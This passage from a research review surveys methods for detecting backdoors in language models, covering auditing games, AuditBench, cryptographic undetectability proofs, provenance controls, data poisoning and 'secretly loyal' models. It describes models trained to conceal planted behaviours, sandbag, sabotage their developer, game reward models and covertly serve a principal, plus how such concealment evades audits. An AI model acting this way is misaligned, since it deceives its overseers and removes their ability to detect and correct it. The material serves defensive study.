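Some signs of tampering appeared even in tests that weren't looking for a particular behaviour. The backdoored models scored within about 2.5 percentage points of their clean controls on three general benchmarks, but the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Backdoors that suppressed refusals tended to lower the TruthfulQA score, while those that made the writing negative tended to raise it.

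Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could use such shifts as a warning. But they measured the shifts against clean controls with otherwise identical training, and an examiner doesn't have such a control. Without it, a score that is five points too high looks like the score of a slightly better model. The unusual number of jailbreaks is a more practical warning because an examiner can count them in the suspect model alone.

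An attacker might also try to prevent side effects. The team trained some backdoored models to keep their internal activity on ordinary inputs close to that of the original model. This worked for negative writing in most of the smaller models, which wrote negatively on about 68 per cent of triggered prompts and 3 per cent of others. It mostly failed for refusal, where the average attack success rate was about 9 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for ordinary backdoors. The training also badly damaged the general ability of the 8-billion-parameter model.

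The effect of pruning, which deletes parts of a network, also depended on the behaviour. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of the refusal backdoors from about 21 to 10 per cent, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For negative writing, removing half the heads or layers cut the rate from 46 to about 26 per cent, with a similar drop in test score. Removing 90 per cent of the network raised the rate of negative writing to between 61 and 81 per cent, even though the models' test scores fell to the level of guessing.

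The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, is more pessimistic than *ToxScreen*, warning that a search for backdoors is likely to find jailbreaks instead. *ToxScreen* concludes that triggers can be recovered with realistic access, but that no method finds every backdoor. Its more hopeful conclusion rests largely on the token look-up, where the team had already put the answer among the candidates. The ICML abstract also reports that the internal directions linked to backdoors differ consistently from those for the same kind of bad behaviour without a trigger. This would help explain why pushing the search towards weaker refusal did not lead to the triggers.

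### The hidden-objective auditing game

If an examiner had to know the behaviour in advance, investigators who did not know it should fail. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams of researchers had to discover the secret aim of a specially trained model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained it. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. One document might describe how reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

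Three of the four teams worked out the objective. Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. That rate may be higher than the agents would achieve on a new model, because Anthropic had also used this task while developing the agent. The most useful tools were searching the training data and examining internal activity, and an examiner in *ToxScreen* would have only the second.

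The result contradicts the claim that an investigator must already know the behaviour, but it provides little evidence about secret triggers because the model had no trigger phrase. Its habits depended on ordinary topics, so an investigator who asked for a few recipes might notice the chocolate in them. The difficult part was working out why one model had so many unrelated habits.

### AuditBench

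Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, because a single model is a small test. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They combined each of these with two methods of training the model to conceal the behaviour, which gave four models for each behaviour.

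An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It was told that the model had a planted behaviour but not which one. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The table shows the results when it also had one of several other tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
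|---|---|
| Batches of unfinished text for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access, though many commercial services don't offer the sampling methods they use. In all three, a second model wrote the prompts. When the agent had to write them itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. Steering the model towards honesty made the agent less effective, because the model often reported faults it did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

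The planting method mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and had stronger concealment training. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

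None of the 14 behaviours had an arbitrary trigger string, but several appeared only in certain situations. One model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, since the agent had no reason to say it worked there. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote users who said they were Anthropic researchers, and the agent then compared how the model treated different users. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had reproduced the trigger from its training data, much as models do with the Microsoft scanner, and the agent did not need to know about the behaviour beforehand.

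In other cases, the agent had good evidence but did not understand it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the tests it had seen. A tool that examined the model's internal activity pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking an idea is easier than coming up with the right one. This supports a more modest version of Hughes and colleagues' view, that naming the behaviour makes the search much easier but is not always necessary.

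AuditBench can't test their argument about false positives, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. An agent would not have been penalised for reporting ten plausible planted behaviours in a model that had none. The models also kept any odd behaviours Llama already had, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that an agent might report one of those instead of the planted one.

### Asking the model

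An examiner who doesn't know what behaviour to look for could ask the model. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, before concealment training, models that had learned their behaviour from documents admitted it in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts. Models that had learned from conversations did so for about 9 per cent, which is more surprising because the conversations showed the behaviour without describing it. After the stronger concealment training, the rates fell to about 2 per cent for the models trained on documents and 1 per cent for those trained on conversations.

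Concealment training can also defeat less direct questions. In the original auditing game, having the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of attempts, and having it complete a sentence about the assistant did so in 11.4 per cent. Even at the lower rate, an auditor who made 100 attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting at least one clue. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that both techniques almost stopped working on the open replication of that model after concealment training.

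Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to restore these admissions. They made hundreds of copies of one model and planted a different known behaviour in each. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour:

$$
\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]
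$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the change that planted behaviour $i$, $A$ is the adapter, $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct description, and $\oplus$ means adding one set of weights to another. Only $A$ changes during this training, so it has to learn something that works for all the copies. A further round of training rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones.

On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59 per cent of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but the best rate in the AuditBench paper is 58.0 per cent, which would make the lead very small. The adapter correctly described 50 of the 56 models at least once. On the replica of the hidden-objective model, it revealed 16 of the 52 biases, while the researchers' questioning without it revealed two. It never revealed the underlying aim of pleasing reward models.

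The method has had some success with behaviours that depend on a trigger. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on nine models that complied with harmful requests only when the requests were in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of them reported at least once that they would comply, but none mentioned the cipher. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) also found that backdoored models could not reliably name their triggers, though further reinforcement learning could teach them to.

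An adapter might therefore supply the target behaviour that an examiner needs before starting a search like those in *ToxScreen*. However, it works only on models that descend from the one it was trained on, so the examiner needs that original model and could not use the adapter on a model of unknown origin.

### A contest with undisclosed behaviours

In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest that came closer to the situation Hughes and colleagues have in mind. It planted backdoors in three language models with 671 billion weights each, and in a smaller one for practice. The organisers told entrants that each model had a hidden trigger that caused "dramatically different behavior", but did not say what the behaviour was. Entrants had the full weights of the three large models and could query them online and see their internal activity.

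tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that about 15 people found the practice backdoor, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The first large model's planted behaviour was computing the next step of a mathematical simulation, which nobody would list as a behaviour to fear.

The entrants also found many things that looked like backdoors but were not. In tushard's strongest case, a harmless opening line, such as a greeting or the time of day, made the first model write a login check that compared passwords as plain text, while without the line it wrote a safer version. The effect was repeatable, and some small changes to the wording removed it. Anyone looking for insecure code would have had good reason to report it, but it was not what Jane Street had planted. His best candidate for the second model looked just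 as convincing until he tried it on the first model and got the same response.

These are the false positives that Hughes and colleagues predict. But three people in the contest did find a backdoor without knowing the behaviour, so it is possible. The success rate is unclear because we don't know how many entrants were serious.

### When the investigators know the behaviour

Anthropic has also tested auditors who knew what they were looking for. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. The three models mainly sabotaged tasks from inside the company, so the situation acted as a trigger, though some sabotage spread to other coding work. A human auditor had two hours to study about 2,100 test conversations per model and decide which models were saboteurs.

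The human auditor classified all five models correctly and was more than 97 per cent confident about each saboteur. The automated agent that had produced the conversations identified only one of the three saboteurs in its overall reports and scores. It had found clear examples of sabotage in the other two, but these got lost among thousands of conversations in which even the harmless models sometimes misbehaved. Knowing the behaviour helped the auditor decide which conversations mattered. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

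Hints also helped in experiments on convolutional networks, which are much simpler than large language models. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team trained two nearly identical networks, one on harmless data and the other on data that included a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to work out which was which. With hints, methods that searched for inputs that made the networks fail were right every time. The other techniques had mixed results. The investigators had a clean model for comparison.

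Knowing which behaviour to look for may not be enough to find it. In one game, a team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, and another team tried to identify them with ten methods, including questioning the models, examining their internal activity and giving them further training. None was reliable, according to Shenoy and colleagues. Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on two of these models, and 33.0 per cent of the answers mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8 per cent of the answers from AuditBench models, none of which had been trained to sandbag.

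## The view that the history of the weights must be secured

Scanners and audits examine a finished model. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, no practical examination of the weights can reveal whether they contain a backdoor. If that were also true of language models, a buyer could trust a model only by knowing its history, including what data the developer used, who could change the weights, and whether the file in use is the one the developer approved.

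### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began this line of research. It gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company may know a secret way to alter any application slightly, such as by changing the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

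The formal definition compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting models apart. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, write the definition as a game. A coin toss $b$ decides whether the examiner receives a clean model or a backdoored one, and the examiner makes a guess $b'$. The examiner's advantage is

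$$
\text{Adv} = \left|\,2\Pr[b' = b] - 1\,\right|
$$

An examiner who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient examiner's advantage shrinks towards 0 as the network grows.

Black-box undetectability holds only against an examiner who can query the model but not inspect its weights. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because even an examiner with the weights and training data can't tell whether the model has a backdoor.

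### The signature analogy

A digital signature works like a seal that anyone can recognise but only its owner can make. The owner signs messages with a secret key and publishes a second key for checking the signatures. Suppose a guard follows the normal rules unless a visitor presents a letter with a valid seal. An inspector could test the guard with millions of unsealed or badly forged letters and see only normal behaviour. Even an inspector who had seen several genuine letters could not produce a new one.

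Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor of this kind. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, nobody without the key can find, in a reasonable time, even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

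That remains true for someone who has the weights, but the theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor is invisible to them. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures. In the analogy, an inspector who reads the guard's instructions might find the rule about the seal. The inspector still couldn't forge a letter, but would have good reason to dismiss the guard.

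The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. They apply to networks with a single hidden layer of randomly generated weights, where training sets only the output layer. For one type of network, the proof relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, which are also the basis of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For another, it relies on the difficulty of finding a small group of nodes, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph.

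In both cases, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The company could therefore prove to the bank that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers or take part in generating them. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such proofs take far more work than the training alone, and that the proofs suit a client who needs only computing power better than one who also needs expertise.

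Training normally changes all of a language model's many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor hidden in a network's random starting weights would survive ordinary training.

### Theorems about deeper networks

Choudhary and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to image classifiers that somebody has already trained, including vision transformers. Their proof relies on a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection. The examiner receives samples of $d$ numbers each and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

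$$
\mathcal{N}(0, I_d) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal{N}(0, I_d + \theta v v^{\top})
$$

The left-hand distribution is pure noise. Samples from the right-hand one vary slightly more along a hidden direction $v$ that involves only a few of the $d$ coordinates, and $\theta$ sets how much more. If 22 of 512 coordinates matter, there are about $2 \times 10^{38}$ possible sets to try. Researchers believe that no fast method can tell the two distributions apart when $\theta$ is small enough. Choudhary and colleagues prove that it is at least as hard to tell their backdoored classifier from a clean reference, which is the original classifier with random noise added to its weights.

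They also tried three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on nine combinations of network and dataset. The average advantage was 0.12. If half the models had backdoors, a detector with that advantage would be right about 56 per cent of the time.

However, some of these backdoors would be easy to notice in practice. On one set of photographs, the backdoor reduced a network's accuracy from 86.8 to 78.3 per cent, while the clean reference stayed at 86.8. An examiner who knew what accuracy to expect could tell those two apart with an ordinary test, though the vision transformer lost only 0.2 points on the same photographs. The larger drop doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow without limit. The theorem also doesn't rule out detection by comparison with the original file, which would show a buyer at once that the weights had been changed.

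Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove something stronger for a different class of networks. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power would have an advantage of at most roughly

$$
\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{m/n}
$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of values in the input and $m$ is the smaller number to which the first layer reduces them. If $n$ is 10,000 times $m$, the square root is 1 per cent.

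The networks must have a first layer of random weights that training never changes, remaining layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a fixed range. The backdoor is also unusual, because the trainer knows a secret change that can be added to any input to give a very different input with almost the same output. Such a change could help someone cause a false negative in a security system.

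A clean network of this type also contains such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The weights therefore look the same in both cases, and only the trainer's knowledge differs. This is the clearest argument for securing a model's history, since only evidence of how the trainer drew the random numbers could distinguish an honest trainer from a dishonest one. However, the result doesn't apply to an ordinary language model, because training changes its first layer, and it doesn't cover a trigger that makes a model write insecure code.

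*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) covers language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a rewritten version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues say that this technique is far from practical and that even the honest models in the theorem must contain obfuscated programs. Ordinary open-weight models don't contain such programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) targets more practical classifiers, and according to Bogdanov and colleagues its evidence includes experiments in which the backdoors survived several defences.

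An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on disabling backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is sometimes possible. Their method uses known mathematical structure in the correct answers, such as a nearly linear relationship to the inputs, so it works however the attacker built the model. The correct answers to questions in ordinary language have no known structure of that kind.

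### Whether the theorems cover ordinary training

In the white-box theorems, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers directly, whereas someone who poisons training data controls only examples. Goldwasser and colleagues already suspected that poisoned data would not produce an undetectable backdoor, because some existing defences can find traces of the poisoning.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit. Let $V(x)$ be the attacker's rule, equal to 1 if the input $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a set $S$ of examples labelled by this rule. Let $B$ be a check on whether the model gives the target behaviour. Then

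$$
h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)
$$

is itself a way of recognising triggers, and it is wrong only as often as the backdoor is. A defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and obtain the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the attacker to teach. Kaneko concludes that poisoned examples alone can't give a backdoor the protection that a secret key gives a signature.

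Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In some experiments, the inputs were lists of sixteen numbers, and the trigger was either a high number in one secret position or the result of a secret calculation on all sixteen. Others used published backdoors triggered by sentence structure, style or word patterns. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's reconstruction separated triggered inputs from others. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Ranges cover the four models, and single figures are averages.

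| Trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| High number in one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret calculation on all sixteen numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The attacker's models scored 82 to 87 per cent on their own training examples for the sixteen-number calculation. They had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule, so the backdoor failed on new inputs.

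The defender in this table had as many labelled examples as the attacker, including thousands of triggers, whereas an examiner who has just downloaded a suspect model has none. Kaneko acknowledges this and says that the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

In another experiment, the defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present. When the set had one or two strings, the examples found this way worked as well as correctly labelled ones, but when it had ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact target response, which an examiner might not know.

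Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender could instead judge one input at a time as the model runs. In their game, the attacker has to insert a backdoor for a trigger chosen at random, and the defender has to tell that trigger from a normal input. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of success is

$$
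\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)
$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs whose answers the backdoor changes, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". VC measures how flexible the class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in ten million, the defender fails about once in 10,000 attempts. A network with billions of weights is so flexible that the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change an extremely small share of answers.

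Christiano and colleagues prove that defenders with limited computing power have a feasible defence whenever the class of models is efficiently learnable. They also use obfuscation to prove that no such defence is feasible for the class of all programs of reasonable size. Ordinary trained models lie somewhere between these cases.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also applies the impossibility results to attackers who construct the weights and Kaneko's result to those who use poisoned data. The impossibility results therefore don't show that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* or the Microsoft experiments are undetectable. But they weaken any promise that a scanner could catch every attacker, because someone who publishes a checkpoint can alter its weights however they like.

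### Protecting the file

Banerjee and Aarne propose a practical programme for securing a model's history. They argue that developers need several layers of protection because attackers can design backdoors to evade the available tests. They don't base the programme on the theorems, and they want developers to keep testing finished models as well.

The simplest measure is to compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. If a developer regularly checks the running model against the hash of the approved version, an attacker can't replace it with a poisoned copy unnoticed. The check doesn't depend on how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor, so it would also expose the changes that Choudhary and colleagues make. But it shows only that the file is the approved one, so it would miss a backdoor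 that the model learned before approval. It would also miss a trigger that an attacker put in the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives to a model) rather than the weights.

Hashes are less useful during training, because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend signed checkpoints. For each one, the developer keeps a signed record of the data sources, training settings and test results, which makes unauthorised changes between checkpoints visible. A signed checkpoint can still be harmful, because the signature only proves who approved it.

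Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to the weights a lesser threat, since developers can compare a model's performance with earlier checkpoints. Their examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. Microsoft has reported a hidden behaviour planted by editing fewer than ten neurons, which suggests that more careful changes might not show up in such a comparison. Signed checkpoints would be a better defence against such changes.

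A complete history would also record the weights, data and random numbers at every step of training, which could in principle expose the tampering with random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. But the record would be hard to store. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would need 200,000 terabytes. Auditors would also find it hard to check the record by repeating the training, because two runs with the same settings usually don't give exactly the same weights.

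### Controlling who can make changes

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve any change to the training data, the data filters or the model in use. This would stop a single employee, or an outsider with one employee's password, from swapping a model, but not a group acting together. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls. Approvers also depend on test results, which may look normal for a backdoored model.

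Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data in storage where files can't be changed once written, checking hashes regularly, and logging every filter or edit. These measures protect the data only once the developer has stored it, so they wouldn't stop a contractor from delivering poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne say that suppliers still lack good ways to prove that their data is sound.

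The record should also state which model wrote any artificial training data. In a separate post, Banerjee describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that preferred owls wrote only sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Reading the numbers would not reveal the preference. But the effect occurs only when both models come from the same base model, so a developer who knows which model wrote the numbers can treat them with more suspicion.

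A trustworthy archive of the training data could also help with detection. Banerjee suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. If the data contains the trigger, the examiner doesn't have to guess it. The examiner might still need to know which behaviour to look for, and the test would take a lot of computation for a large model. It would also miss what Banerjee calls inductive backdoors, where the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from harmless-looking examples that contain neither.

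### Poisoned public text

None of these controls stops an attacker who publishes poisoned text and waits for a developer to collect it. The developer would store the text securely, record its address correctly and sign the resulting model. The record would help investigators trace the source only if somebody had already noticed the problem.

Banerjee describes a case that involved no tampering. Pliny the Liberator, who also reported poisoning DeepSeek R1, had posted many prompts for bypassing safety rules on the social network X, whose posts were used to train the model Grok 4. According to Banerjee, a very short prompt associated with those posts was then enough to remove the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee does not think this was intentional, so the behaviour was not strictly planted, but an attacker could use the same route deliberately.

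Data filters are the main defence here, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that they can be accurate enough. If 250 poisoned documents are sufficient and a filter removes a share $r$ of them, the attacker needs

$$
N = \frac{250}{1 - r}
$$

documents. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent raises the number to 250,000. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, that would still be only about 0.0003 per cent of the text.

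The same calculation can support a more hopeful conclusion. Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments implied that an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the data. An additional filter of this quality would raise that to about 190 million, which would be much harder to make unnoticed. Such a filter would be hard to build without also removing a great deal of harmless text. If it wrongly removed 1 per cent of 100 trillion tokens, the developer would lose a trillion. Attackers can also write poison that filters don't recognise. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked.

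It is unclear how often anyone succeeds in poisoning public text on purpose. Banerjee discusses the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles apparently aimed at AI systems, and finds no good evidence that these articles have changed a model through its training data.

### Official guidance

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in other countries published *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide to protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* reports that it covers risks from the data supply chain, poisoned data, and gradual changes in data over time. The guide sets out ten steps, beginning with checks on data sources. It is advice, which CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged"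 defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review.

In November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Maia Hamin's draft taxonomy of attacks. It has the same title as the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The draft covers data poisoning and ways to reduce the harm from attacks, but its purpose is to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary.

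Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to go further and write detailed, voluntary technical guidance for protecting models throughout development. They also propose exercises in which government teams attack developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models. They argue mainly from principle that these controls work, and such exercises could show how well they work against a capable attacker.

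## The view that fixed triggers are the lesser danger

Most research on backdoors deals with attackers who choose both the trigger and the response in advance. Some researchers think this is the easier problem. They worry more about secret loyalty, in which a model covertly works for a particular person, company or government (its "principal"). A fully loyal model would judge for itself when and how to help its principal.

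Suppose an attacker tampers with a company's purchasing assistant to benefit a supplier called Harrow. With a fixed backdoor, the assistant might approve any invoice that contains a code word. A secretly loyal assistant might act in ways the attacker never scripted, such as recommending Harrow's bid in one conversation, playing down a complaint about Harrow in another, and staying neutral in a third because an auditor seems to be reading.

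Kwon and colleagues argue for more work on secret loyalties in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at ICML 2026. They place these loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. One scale describes what activates the loyalty, from a narrow trigger to the model's constant assessment of its situation. The other describes what the model then does, from a single prescribed action to whatever it thinks will help the party it serves. An ordinary backdoor is at the narrow end of both scales. Mixtures are possible, such as a code phrase that switches on a broad loyalty.

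*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains why secretly loyal models could do more harm than models with fixed triggers. A loyal model that did AI research could train the same loyalty into its successors, so the attacker would not need to tamper with each new model. The main danger it describes is that company executives or governments could use such models to seize power.

### What an examiner could look for

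A secretly loyal model may act on its interpretation of a situation rather than on a fixed trigger. Neural Cleanse and the Microsoft scanner would then have no trigger to recover.

An examiner can instead ask who would benefit from tampering. A trigger can be almost any string, but relatively few people and organisations have both a motive and the means to tamper with a leading model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* guesses that there are about 25 high-priority principals, including senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if every insider with access to the training systems is included. Each name takes far more work to check than a string does. The examiner needs realistic conversations in which the principal has something to gain, and the same conversations with other names for comparison, because models favour some people and countries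 even without tampering.

A loyal model may also give an examiner more reasoning to observe. It has to consider whether a situation offers an opportunity even when it decides to do nothing, whereas an ordinary backdoor can stay inactive until its trigger appears. *How to train your model organism* (2026) offers some indirect support. The paper planted biases in a set of models and measured how often the written reasoning behind a biased answer openly used the bias. This rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of black-box audits. But the paper tested biases, not loyalties, and a model that hid its loyalty well might keep it out of its written reasoning.

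### An experiment with a narrow loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician, whom they do not name. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards political violence. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

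Models of every size showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of suitable test conversations. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the activating situation, and in at most 1 per cent of those where a different politician would benefit. One variant of the middle-sized model was less precise, showing the behaviour in 19 per cent of conversations about other politicians, most often ones who resembled the principal. The *ToxScreen* backdoor for one president's name spread to others in a similar way.

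The researchers then audited the models with five black-box techniques. They asked about the loyalty directly, wrote the opening words of the model's answer, wrote the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad, had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write the user's side of the conversation. They ran ten prompts three times for each technique, for a total of 150 responses per model at each level of knowledge.

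At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, they also knew about secret loyalties, and at the third, they also knew what activated this particular loyalty. The table combines these three levels under "name unknown". In the last two columns, the auditor knew the principal's name, and in the final column they also knew the activating situation.

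| Model size | Share of data poisoned | Loyalty in suitable conversations | Found, name unknown | Found, name known | Found, name and situation known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | about 65% | 70.0% | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7B | about 65% | 69.5% | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 32B | about 65% | 70.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| 7B | 12.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 7B | 6.25% | 64.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
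| 7B | 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Knowing the name helped the auditor more than knowing the situation, which supports starting from a list of principals. The rates still stayed low, but an auditor who runs 150 prompts needs only one clear admission, and five of the six models gave at least one when the auditor knew the name.

The zeros partly result from strict scoring. A response counted only if it revealed the principal, the activating situation and the behaviour together. Lamerton and Roger had good reason to be strict, since models under pressure often invent hidden objectives, but a real auditor might follow up on a partial confession. The prompts were also few and handwritten, and similar techniques helped the *AuditBench* agent only when a second model wrote the prompts.

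Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with a model, and ran it 20 times per model at each level. Its scores did not reliably separate loyal models from untouched ones until they gave it both the name and the situation. At that point, reviewers found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three main models. The untouched 1.5B model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its conversations, more than its loyal counterpart, so a high rate means little without an untouched model for comparison.

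The better comparison is between names. When the researchers gave the same tests to the 7B model with four other politicians in place of the principal, the principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. An examiner could therefore try every combination of name and situation. With $|A|$ names, $|C|$ situations and $k$ conversations for each pair, the cost is

$$
N = |A| \times |C| \times k
$$

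Testing 25 names in 10 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, takes 5,000 conversations, which a large developer could run. Testing 2,000 names the same way takes 400,000. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad list. Situations are harder to cover than names because nobody has a short list of them.

White-box access may help. *LoyalLens* (2vane) describes a small prototype that perfectly separated loyal models from matched controls by their internal activity, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. However, the method needs a clean control that differs from the suspect model only in the loyalty, and examiners seldom have one. A probe for one principal also did not work for another.

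The loyalty in this experiment was much narrower than the one Kwon and colleagues fear most. Lamerton and Roger chose the types of situation and response, so their models did not have to work out what would serve the politician. Lamerton and Roger place such models between ordinary backdoors and full secret loyalties. The experiment shows that weak black-box audits miss a narrow loyalty. A model that pursued its principal's interests everywhere would act on its loyalty more often and might be easier to catch.

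### Finding the training examples

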